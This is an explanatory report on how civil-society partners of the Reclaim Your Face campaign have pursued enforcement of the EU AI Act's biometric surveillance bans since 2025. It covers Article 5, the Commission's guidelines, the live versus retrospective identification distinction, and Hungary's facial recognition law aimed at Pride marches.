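# Reclaim Your Face partners and the enforcement of the EU AI Act's biometric bans since 2025

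## The campaign and the ban it won

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of European civil-society groups that wants the EU to outlaw biometric mass surveillance. The coalition uses this as an umbrella term for watching people in public spaces, without individual suspicion, by means of biometric data such as measurements of faces, voices or gait. The campaign started in November 2020, led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The European Commission was then preparing the proposal that became the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* reproduces remarks to Politico in which EDRi's Ella Jakubowska said the campaign wanted to make the issue impossible for EU and national leaders to ignore.

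The campaign asked for a complete ban, most clearly in an open letter from 53 organisations, Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022). The Commission's draft already restricted police use of live facial recognition. The signatories wanted a ban with no exceptions, covering private companies as well as public bodies, and retrospective identification (run later on recorded images) as well as live. Unlocking a phone or walking through a passport gate would have stayed legal.

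The coalition also tried a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that obliges the Commission to respond formally if it gathers a million signatures across at least seven countries within a year. The initiative fell far short, with Reclaim Your Face counting a little over 70,000 signatures by May 2022.

The European Parliament was more receptive, calling for a ban in a non-binding report in 2021 and backing a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023. The deal reached that December, after three days of negotiation, departed from Parliament's position by allowing exceptions, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, credits EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now with an important role in the Act's bans, which outnumber those in the first proposal. It also cautions that more prohibition does not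 necessarily mean better regulation, because AI can serve some fundamental rights as well as threaten others.

### Who counts as a partner

*The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, on Reclaim Your Face's website, ends with two membership lists. One names the 22 organisations that lead the movement, and the other names more than fifty "campaign partners". A group on either list is a partner in the ordinary sense.

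The campaign's list of leaders includes EDRi, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), the Austrian group epicenter.works and Italy's Hermes Center. The longer list includes AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Italy's Privacy Network. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, which is important in the Hungarian case, is on neither list, so it is an ally of the campaign.

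The campaign itself has gone quiet. The newest release on its press page is the letter of May 2022. Its spring 2024 assessment of the final Act appeared under the byline of Jakubowska, by then EDRi's head of policy, and EDRi published the practical guide that followed on its own site. The partners therefore seem to have done most of the work since the ban took effect, under their own names.

### What the Act forbids

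The live identification ban is Article 5(1)(h) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It forbids law enforcement bodies to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, and the Act defines nearly every term in that rule:

- Remote biometric identification checks people's biometric data against a reference database to find out who they are, usually from some way off and without their taking an active part.
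- "Real-time" means that capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Short delays still count, so police cannot escape the ban by building in a pause.
- A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it.
- Law enforcement takes in the police, other bodies with police powers and anyone acting on their behalf.

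In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police putting mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. The regulator also notes that this ban, unlike the others in Article 5, applies only to use, so selling such a system does not breach it. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces for its own purposes does not breach it either, though the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, still applies.

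Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence in Annex II of the Act, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

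The European Commission's *Annex II* page lists sixteen types of crime: terrorism; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; drug trafficking; trafficking in weapons, munitions or explosives; murder and grievous bodily injury; trade in human organs or tissue; smuggling of nuclear or radioactive material; kidnapping, hostage-taking and unlawful restraint; crimes that the International Criminal Court can try; hijacking of aircraft or ships; rape; environmental crime; organised or armed robbery; sabotage; and taking part in a criminal organisation involved in any of these. The list leaves out petty offences, but "environmental crime" and "sabotage" are broad labels, and whether an offence meets the four-year threshold depends on the sentences each country sets.

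Three other bans in Article 5 concern biometrics. Article 5(1)(e) forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. Article 5(1)(f) forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) forbids systems that categorise people by their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership. This last ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

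The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It did not change the live identification ban or its safeguards.

### The procedure for each use

Even when a use fits one of the three purposes, police must follow the procedure in Article 5(2) to (7). Under Article 5(2), they may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. They must consider the harm that would follow without the system and the consequences for the rights of everyone it affects. Before using the system, the police force must complete a written fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In a justified emergency, it may register the system later, but it must still complete the assessment first.

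Article 5(3) also requires prior authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That body needs objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must keep the period, the area and the people concerned to the strict minimum. Here too, police may start without authorisation in an emergency if they request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Even with authorisation, nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

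The remaining safeguards concern reporting. Police must report each use, without sensitive operational data, to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act (Article 5(4)). Those authorities report to the Commission every year, including on the number of authorisation requests decided and their outcomes, and the Commission publishes its own annual report from the aggregated figures (Article 5(6) and (7)). The public should eventually learn roughly how often police use live identification, but probably not much about any particular deployment.

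### Why national law decides

Under Article 5(5), police can use these exceptions only in a member state that has passed its own law authorising live identification. That law must set out how police request authorisation and who supervises them, and specify which of the three purposes and which Annex II offences it covers. The state must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting the law.

A state that passes no such law keeps a complete ban on live identification by police. The Act also lets states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification in general, so a national parliament could ban retrospective identification too. States need this permission because, under the Act's opening recital, they may not impose their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

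### Dates and fines

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the date they became enforceable. In the six months between, a police force could break the bans without risking a fine under the Act.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of annual turnover, as AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) explained when the bans took effect. This maximum matters less for the ban on live identification, which is aimed at police. Article 99(8), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined. National courts or other national bodies impose the fines, depending on the legal system. A government can therefore write the law that allows its police to use live identification and also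 decide how much they can be fined for exceeding it.

EU institutions fall under a separate regime. Their privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, can fine them, and the maximum fine for a breach of Article 5 is €1.5 million, according to the law firm CMS.

If the national law itself breaks the Act, fining a police force does little to fix the problem. The Commission can then open an infringement procedure against the state, which may end up before the EU Court of Justice. The partners have pressed the Commission to open one against Hungary.

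### The plan of May 2024

EDRi had its strategy ready before the Act entered into force. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), which Jakubowska wrote with help from across the coalition, treats the Act as a disappointment that campaigners could still use. She mainly feared that a law meant to restrain live facial recognition would end up legitimising it. She wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed the practice.

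She saw gaps well beyond the three exceptions. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems for national security from the whole Act. Borders and migration detention centres do not count as publicly accessible spaces. In some countries the "administrative authority" that approves a use could be a police body, which she called "marking their own homework". Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, worried that police might use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out AI, to test live systems on real streets without an impact assessment or registration.

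The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk and does not ban it. EDRi argued that it was "de-facto banned" until states updated their laws to meet the Act's conditions, which it expected to apply from around mid-2026. AlgorithmWatch's reading was much bleaker. It said the Act does not ban the practice at all, and suspicion of any crime is enough to justify it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* now gives a later starting date for the relevant high-risk rules, 2 December 2027. In August 2026, EDRi's chapter on the subject still had only a heading and the words "Coming July/August 2024".

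Campaigners turned to national law because Article 5(5) makes the exceptions depend on it, so they could try to stop those laws from passing. EDRi admitted that working on as many as 27 national laws instead of one EU text could be much harder. It preferred national bans on all remote biometric identification, live or retrospective, regardless of who uses it, and the guide supplies model wording. Germany and Austria looked the most promising. Austria's government had complained during the negotiations that the exceptions were "too far-reaching".

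Where a ban had little support, EDRi suggested that partners try to prevent any authorising law. This is simpler than winning a ban and avoids a bad compromise, but the next government can undo it. If a law was coming anyway, EDRi suggested trying to narrow it. Partners could press for fewer exceptions, strike out "foreseeable" terrorist threats, raise the sentence threshold from four years to six, cut offences such as sabotage and environmental crime, and insist on authorisation by a judge, with no emergency route. The next steps were complaints to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, and litigation in national and European courts.

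The legal readings behind this plan vary in strength. EDRi took the word "confirm" in Article 5(2) to mean that police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out untargeted searches. Korff agreed, citing the EU Court of Justice's case law on airline passenger records. But the exception for suspects covers their "localisation or identification", and "identification" would be an odd word if police always had to know the suspect's name first.

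EDRi also held that EU law already prohibits remote biometric identification by anyone other than the police. It relied on a recital recording that data protection authorities have issued decisions prohibiting such uses. The recital is useful evidence of how regulators read the GDPR, but it does not establish a general ban. The guide's claim that urgency lets police skip the impact assessment is wrong. Article 5(2) excuses only the registration, so a partner who relied on the guide would concede more to a government than the Act does.

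National laws would take time, but the Commission still had to write guidelines on how to interpret the prohibitions. Lobbying over these guidelines was the first job on EDRi's list, and it urged groups to start at once.

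## How the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban

The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on how the prohibitions work in practice. In November 2024 the Commission opened a consultation through its AI Office, which oversees the Act. The Commission wanted the guidelines to help authorities and companies before the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but didn't publish them until 4 February.

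In the covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the European Commission approved the draft guidelines but did not yet adopt them. It formally adopted them in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a University of Trento summary.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published in February, is 135 pages long and is not binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the bans. The Commission would also struggle to take a government to court by arguing for a stricter reading than the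 one it published. In a passage directly useful to campaigners, the Commission says the bans have direct effect, so people can ask a national court for an injunction even where no authority can yet impose a fine.

The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience required it, but does not appear to have revised them by early December 2026. They do not cover the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, because it did not exist when the Commission wrote them. That ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

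### What civil society asked for

The consultation closed on 11 December 2024. On 16 January 2025 (the date given in Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*), 23 organisations published a joint statement, the AI Act civil society coalition and #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*. The signatories included EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and Douwe Korff. They complained that the Commission had given little notice, published no draft to comment on and asked leading questions. In one question, it asked for examples of systems to exclude from the definition of AI, but not for examples of systems to include.

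The signatories wanted the Commission to read the bans broadly, because their purpose is to prevent harm. The Commission instead aimed for a "proportionate" reading that would also promote innovation and legal certainty. The statement covered social scoring, predictive policing and emotion recognition too, but these were its main demands on identification, scraping and categorisation:

| Demand | Result in the guidelines |
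|---|---|
| Posters or flyers about cameras do not make people "actively involved" | Accepted |
| A delay is significant only after at least 24 hours | No fixed period |
| The live ban covers developing systems for export | No, it covers only use |
| A full ban on retrospective identification | No |
| Any scraped face must have a link to a crime | No such condition |
| Delete the definition of a facial recognition database | Kept, in broad terms |
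| The categorisation ban covers ethnicity and gender identity | Left unclear |
| The exception for labelling datasets applies only in law enforcement | No, others may use it |

Two of these demands, extending the ban to exports and to retrospective identification, had almost no chance. Article 5(1)(h) bans "the use" of "real-time" systems, and the Commission could hardly widen that through guidelines. The groups had already failed to get both changes from the legislators. Their demands on the 24-hour minimum, scraping and categorisation concerned wording that was more open to interpretation.

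### Scraping and categorisation

The scraping ban matters to police because a face search needs a database. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a "vacuum cleaner" that sucks up as many images as possible. The ban does not cover police who tell a tool to collect only pictures of one suspect or a defined group of victims. The signatories worried about bystanders, since CCTV footage of a crime also shows people who had nothing to do with it. The Commission did not adopt their condition, but it said police and companies may not get around the ban by building a database group by group if the result is the same as scraping everyone.

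The signatories also worried about face search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, which they said claim to store only web addresses or biographical details, not photographs. The Commission's definition of a database is broad enough to cover much of what these services do. It includes any collection of data that a computer can search quickly and that is usable for facial recognition, even if the collection is temporary or decentralised. One example describes a company that takes photographs from Facebook, YouTube and Venmo and converts the faces into mathematical representations, which closely resembles Clearview's approach.

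However, the Commission also says that a tool that takes one person's picture and searches the internet for that face is doing targeted scraping. PimEyes could therefore fall outside the ban if it searched the web afresh each time. But if such a service searches an index it built beforehand, building that index looks like what the Act forbids.

The ban does not cover databases that companies scraped before February 2025, as long as nobody expands them with more untargeted AI scraping, but data protection law still applies to them. The Commission says that untargeted scraping has no legal basis under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive (the EU's data protection rules for police), so a police force that relied on an old scraped database could still be breaking data protection law.

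The Commission interprets the ban on biometric categorisation as covering systems that claim to detect race from a voice, or religion from a face or tattoos. The ban does not cover sorting people by skin or eye colour, nor does it cover sorting them by clothes or accessories, because these are not biometric data. Software that flags headscarves therefore seems to fall outside this ban, even though most of the people it flagged would probably be Muslim women.

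The signatories feared that police or companies would use ethnicity as a proxy for race, and gender identity as a proxy for sexual orientation. The Commission lists estimating a person's ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation, but adds that the ban applies only if every other condition is also met. It does not settle whether ethnicity counts as race.

They also disagreed about the exception for labelling and filtering datasets, which ends with the words "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The groups said the last phrase clearly limits the whole exception to law enforcement. The Commission lets others use the exception too, for instance to correct bias in training data or to sort medical images by skin colour. The grammar allows either reading. The Commission's requirement that datasets be lawfully acquired matters more for police. Its example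 is officers sorting suspected child abuse images by age, hair colour or scars.

### The tests for live identification

The question about posters depended on the word "remote", which describes systems that identify people without their active involvement. The Commission considers people actively involved only if they consciously step in front of a camera positioned to encourage this. Knowing that cameras are there is not enough. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are therefore remote, but a gate that reads a passenger's face as a ticket is not. An officer's body camera also counts as remote if it can identify people and films a demonstration indiscriminately.

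"Publicly accessible" covers places with conditions of entry, such as a concert hall that sells tickets. A border crossing point does not count, but the street leading to it and a nearby forest normally do. The ban does not cover online spaces, so police may run live face matching in a chat room without breaching it.

Whether a search has "law enforcement purposes" depends on who is in charge. The ban does not cover a shopping mall that looks for shoplifters for its own purposes, but it applies if the police entrust the mall with the same search. A company acts on behalf of the police when they instruct it on all major aspects and supervise it. The ban would probably not cover a shop that scans customers on its own initiative and then phones the police.

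The Commission also interpreted the word "confirm" in Article 5(2), which EDRi and Korff had read as requiring police to know whom they were looking for. Under the guidelines, police must have specific individuals in mind, but they do not always need names. They may not scan a festival for anyone with an outstanding warrant, or park a camera van outside a football stadium with a general watchlist. If they have concrete information that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, however, they may load the faces of its members and find out which one turns up. This reading is looser than EDRi's, but it gives EDRi most of the result it wanted.

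### When a delay is significant

The Act does not define a "significant" delay, and the Commission wants authorities to decide case by case. Its rule of thumb is that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. The partners have since used this rule against Hungary's law. The Commission reasons that live systems let police react quickly and follow people as they move. A system that screens visitors as they enter a concert is live. If police film the visitors and run the comparison after the concert because of an incident there, the system is retrospective.

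A delay that meets this rule is certainly long enough, but the words "at least" leave open whether a shorter one might also be. The meaning of "place" is even less clear. If it meant only the pavement in front of the camera, police could avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. It must therefore mean a larger area, but the Commission does not say whether that is the street, the event or the district.

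The groups' 24-hour minimum would have been much easier to check, because a regulator could compare two timestamps. But the groups gave no argument for the figure in their statement, and a search made 20 hours later is hard to describe as one made without significant delay.

Suppose police in a country with no law authorising live identification film a march through a city centre and compare every face with a database of wanted people.

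- After one minute, the ban applies. The marchers are still there, and a short delay still counts as live. There is more doubt if an officer secretly photographs a single marcher with a phone and searches at once. The Commission says only that this "may" fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances.
- After one hour, the answer depends on the march. If it is still going, the ban very probably applies, because officers could still walk up to the person they have identified. If it broke up half an hour ago, most people have probably left and the search counts as retrospective. The Commission does not say whether to judge this for the crowd or for each person, so someone who went home early is a hard case, and so is someone who has passed the camera but is still marching two streets away.
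- After three days, the ban does not apply. The groups' 24-hour rule would have given the same answer.

The Commission gives the example of police who want to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the authorities, an offence carrying up to six months in prison. The police compare street CCTV footage with photographs on social media. The Commission says the Act does not prohibit this, but in a footnote it doubts that the search is strictly necessary. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found live and retrospective facial recognition disproportionate against a protester who posed no risk to public order or transport safety, so the search could still violate human rights law.

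### The rules for retrospective identification

Retrospective identification is a high-risk use, so it is legal subject to conditions. The most important one for police is in Article 26(10). When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is large because the purpose of a search is often to identify an unknown person.

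Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. They must document each use and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Unlike the rules for live use, Article 26(10) has no four-year sentence threshold or closed list of offences.

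These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 but do not yet apply, because the digital omnibus delayed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes remote biometric identification. The legislators explained that technical standards and national enforcement structures were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

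Some police forces may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already in service on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This appears to let a force that starts using a system in autumn 2027 run it for almost three years before Article 26(10) applies. The delay should not weaken the safeguards for live identification, because the Commission had already told police to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment before the high-risk rules start.

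For now, retrospective searches depend on national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The Commission's account gives little support to EDRi's earlier argument that such searches were "de-facto banned" until states updated their laws. The Commission says national law might authorise police to compare suspects' images with a criminal database, and cites a French database created by a 2012 decree.

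### The dispute over the line between live and retrospective

The groups object that police can avoid the ban by waiting to run a search. Statewatch's *Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines* warned that loopholes in the Act left police and border agencies various ways to use supposedly prohibited practices. The Commission concedes part of the difficulty, noting that the same devices increasingly perform both live and later searches, so only the timing separates them. It also says the Act does not stop police from installing cameras capable of live facial recognition, even at places of worship or places popular with LGBT+ people. People walking past such a camera cannot tell whether or when police will search for their faces.

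Waiting can also make a search more powerful, because police can look for one person across weeks of stored footage from many locations, including days when nobody had any reason to suspect them.

The Act's recitals, which the Commission repeats, support keeping the distinction between live and retrospective identification. Live identification takes effect immediately and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result, so a false match can lead an officer to stop the wrong person within minutes. Live identification can also make a large part of the population feel constantly watched. A full ban on retrospective identification would seriously hinder investigations, since detectives could no longer run a CCTV image of a murder suspect against custody photographs. The joint statement does not address this problem.

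The argument about errors is a good one, but it does not apply to a protester whom the police identify correctly. Someone deciding whether to join a march has much the same reason to stay at home whether the police will identify them that afternoon or days later. Article 26(10) is meant to address part of this problem by requiring a link to a crime or another permitted ground. Until it applies, police face either the Act's strictest rules on identification or, in practice, none, depending on how "significant delay" is interpreted.

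## Hungary's facial recognition law and the appeals to the Commission

Hungary was the partners' first serious test of the live identification ban. In February 2025 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán told the organisers of Budapest Pride, an annual LGBTQ+ march, not to bother preparing that year's march. On 18 March, six weeks after the ban took effect, parliament passed a law that let police prohibit the march and use facial recognition to identify anyone who went anyway. According to Amnesty International Hungary's *Legislating Fear* (2025), the governing majority pushed the bill through within a day. The law came into force on 15 April.

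### What the amendments changed

The new law built on one from 2021, which barred under-18s from seeing content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or gender change. The new law added Section 13/A to the Assembly Act, according to *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote for a UN expert on freedom of assembly. The section prohibits any assembly that breaches the 2021 restriction or displays a "substantial element" of the restricted content, a phrase that Hungarian law does not define. The three groups conclude from two judgments of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, that police may ban an assembly merely because one of the speakers is known to be LGBTQI.

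Taking part in a banned assembly became a petty offence with a fine of up to €500. After 30 days the state can collect the fine like a tax, even if an appeal is pending, and offenders cannot do community service or go to jail instead of paying. Organisers can be jailed for up to a year, as can anyone who covers their face at a demonstration, so marchers could not legally hide from the cameras.

Hungarian law had allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015 and for petty offences punishable by imprisonment since 2024. The 2025 amendments extended it to every petty offence, including those that carry only a fine. Campaigners often gave jaywalking as an example.

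### How police make a match

In petty offence cases, police can use an automatic comparison instead of asking trained analysts to compare the images. It works as follows:

1. Police obtain an image of a face. They film almost every demonstration, sometimes from vehicles and drones, and can also use CCTV or any other source.
2. They open a petty offence procedure, which the law requires before a search.
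3. They send the image directly to a central system operated by the Ministry of Energy.
4. The system converts the image into a biometric template, a mathematical description of the face, and compares it with those in a national register.
5. The system returns the five closest matches, each under a technical code, and police may select a suspect from them.

No judge has to approve the search. The law does not specify how police should open a procedure or how many people it can cover, so they could open one on the spot against much of a crowd. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) asked how police would handle thousands of identified demonstrators, the authorities cited only a rule that related cases "may be merged".

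### Whether this is live identification

The partners argued that the law allows what Article 5 of the AI Act forbids. ECNL warned in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) that police could film people at Pride, identify them automatically in real time and investigate them on the spot. The three Hungarian groups used the more careful term "near-real-time".

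Most of the ban's conditions are easy to meet. A marcher filmed from a police van is not actively involved in being identified, and a street is a publicly accessible space. None of the exceptions would apply. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and carries only a fine, and even the organiser's one-year sentence is far below the four-year threshold. According to heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, said Hungary would break the Act even if it invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat.

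Hungary might have had a defence because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, and Hungarian law treats attending a banned assembly as a petty offence. ECNL argued that this classification does not exempt Hungary from EU law. ECNL is probably right, since the police investigate the offence and the state punishes it, and any government could otherwise escape the ban by reclassifying its minor crimes.

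The delay between recording a face and searching for it is harder to assess, because the Hungarian law sets no minimum. Police could search for a marcher's face while the march is still passing, and the Commission's guidelines would treat that search as live even if an officer took a few minutes to choose among the five candidates. If police waited until the following week, Article 5 would not forbid the search.

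The system's speed determined which of these was realistic. Between March and July 2025, HCLU sent freedom of information requests to the police, two ministries, the forensic institute and the data protection authority. The authorities refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy, speed or capacity. Police bodies also said that nobody collected statistics on wrongful identifications. In July, HCLU complained about the refusals to the data protection authority.

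The groups had a strong argument that the law permitted live identification, but they could not show that police were able to do it at a large march. Some campaign material went further than the evidence; EFF, an American digital rights group, for example, wrote that Hungary was "planning to deploy" real-time facial recognition at Budapest Pride.

### What Hungary and the Commission said

The Hungarian government defended the law as child protection. Orbán posted that "we won't let woke ideology endanger our kids", as Nicholls and Stockwell reported for CNN. His minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, said there was "no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban". Neither statement addressed the argument about the AI Act, which the government does not appear to have answered publicly.

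In March 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euractiv that the law's legality under the AI Act depended on whether police used facial recognition live or afterwards. Live use would presumably be a breach. He said data protection rules applied in either case and the Commission would not hesitate to take measures to uphold EU law. In May, 17 member states urged the Commission to use its full powers if Hungary did not change course. The Commission was still examining the law, and a spokesperson gave Euronews much the same answer, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*.

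The Commission's distinction reads Article 5 correctly, since the article bans a use. But it made the answer depend on technical facts that the Hungarian authorities were refusing to disclose. It also limited the question to police conduct, although the Commission can challenge a law itself. In its case against the 2021 law, the Commission asked the EU Court of Justice to declare that Hungary had broken EU law by adopting it. It could have tried the same argument here, since the 2025 amendments gave police a power with no time limit and no prior authorisation. Hungary could have replied that its police were free to use that power lawfully, after the event. The outcome would have been uncertain, but the Commission could have raised the question without proof of a live search.

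### How an infringement procedure works

The Commission begins an infringement procedure with a letter of formal notice, to which the government can reply. If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it sends a reasoned opinion with a deadline, and after that it can refer the state to the Court. The Court's first judgment normally just declares the breach. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for financial penalties. Campaigners can complain to the Commission but cannot make it open a case.

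An infringement procedure can take years. The Commission opened its case against the 2021 law in July 2021 and referred it to the Court in July 2022, according to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*. The judgment came in April 2026. An ordinary procedure opened in spring 2025 would have come too late to help people marching that June.

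The groups therefore also asked for interim measures, which the Court can use to suspend a law until it rules. The Commission has to request them, and the case must already be before the Court.

### The appeals

On 25 March, a week after the vote, HCLU (2025) called on the Commission to act. That spring, civil society groups also asked for interim measures. EFF wrote that the Commission had not responded by late June.

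On 25 June, three days before Budapest Pride, AlgorithmWatch launched a petition with EDRi, ECNL, Liberties and HCLU. AlgorithmWatch's press release, *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025), argued that the Act's exceptions do not cover prosecuting a misdemeanour. The petition asked the Commission to investigate and sanction the breach. It also asked for a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces, with member states closing the Act's loopholes in national law. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* records that the petition eventually collected 51,799 signatures. AlgorithmWatch submitted it to the German Bundestag, which cannot open a procedure against Hungary but could pass the national ban that the petition called for.

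In the same week, nearly 50 organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners. They made two demands:

- an infringement procedure against Hungary for breaking Article 5 of the AI Act;
- interim measures in the existing case against the 2021 law.

The request for interim measures was the more practical of the two because that case was already before the Court. On 5 June the Court's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had advised them to rule against Hungary on every ground. Suspending the 2021 restriction would have undermined the ban on the march, though police would have kept their new facial recognition powers. Liberties' *Facial Recognition to Target Pride in Hungary* added that the Commission should request information from the Hungarian authorities, because they had given evasive and incomplete answers to freedom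 of information requests.

The last of these appeals concerned Pécs, a town in southern Hungary whose Pride march was due on 4 October. After police banned the march in September, ECNL, Liberties and HCLU asked the Commission to open a procedure under the AI Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). They also requested that the procedure be expedited and, if the case went ahead, that interim measures stop Hungary from using the 2025 laws before judgment. Unlike the interim measures proposed in June, these would have covered facial recognition itself.

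The Commission does not seem to have publicly answered either letter beyond its spokespersons' earlier statements. In mid-October ECNL was still urging the Commission to act, and ECNL adviser Karolina Iwańska criticised the Commission's "silence".

The Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement procedure against Hungary under the AI Act. Two detailed chronologies of Hungary's rule-of-law disputes, Wahl's *Hungary* (2025) and Wahl's *Hungary* (2026), cover the period up to mid-August 2026 and list none, though they include the procedure opened over Hungarian media law in December 2025. Wahl concentrates on matters affecting the EU's financial interests and may have omitted an AI Act procedure, but the partners had asked for one and would very likely have announced it.

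### The marches of 2025

Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to get around the Assembly Act by holding Pride as a municipal event. Police banned it anyway, but it went ahead on 28 June. The organisers estimated the crowd at between 100,000 and 200,000, and later estimates exceeded 300,000. About 35,000 people had marched in 2024. The large turnout despite the threat of fines and facial recognition is weak evidence that such threats do not deter people. Zita Hrubi, Budapest Pride's spokesperson, said opposition to the government had mobilised much of the crowd more than support for LGBTQ+ people had. A smaller march with less publicity would offer its participants less protection.

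Police announced that they would not start proceedings against participants, so it appears that nobody was fined for attending. AlgorithmWatch says the police cited legal uncertainties.

Police also do not appear to have used facial recognition against the marchers, although this is harder to establish. Hungarian law requires an open procedure before a search, so without petty offence cases the police had no legal basis for searching people's faces for attendance alone. But they were also criminally investigating the mayor's role, and the law allows facial recognition in criminal cases, so outsiders cannot rule out a search without access to the system's records. The partners' letters and the Hungarian groups' submission document the power to identify marchers but no matches.

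Pécs Pride had no municipal protection, so it was the first march to fall fully under the new rules. The Kúria upheld the police ban, but the organiser held the march anyway. Police later questioned him as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him. The groups do not mention any fines or facial recognition matches for the people who marched with him. Police can keep footage for as long as a procedure lasts, so they could have run facial recognition on it well after the march.

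### The reversal in 2026

In December 2025 police recommended charges against Karácsony too. Prosecutors filed charges against the organisers of both marches in February 2026. On 12 April Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 4 June.

On 21 April, the EU Court ruled in case C-769/22 that the 2021 law breached EU rules on services and data protection, as well as several Charter rights, including human dignity and non-discrimination. For the first time, the Court also found a separate breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values. The dispute was about restrictions on content, not police cameras, and it did not involve the AI Act, which became law three years after the Commission opened the case. The judgment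 still weakened the ban on Pride, because Section 13/A of the Assembly Act depends on the restriction that the Court found unlawful.

Budapest Pride took place again on 27 June 2026, this time with police approval, even though the assembly rules had not changed. The city's police chief had told the city assembly in May that his force saw no reason to ban it. Vatai's *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (2026) attributes the approval to the change of government. The Court's judgment had also given police a legal reason to allow the march. HCLU's Szabolcs Hegyi warned that Section 13/A could still be used to harass marchers in future.

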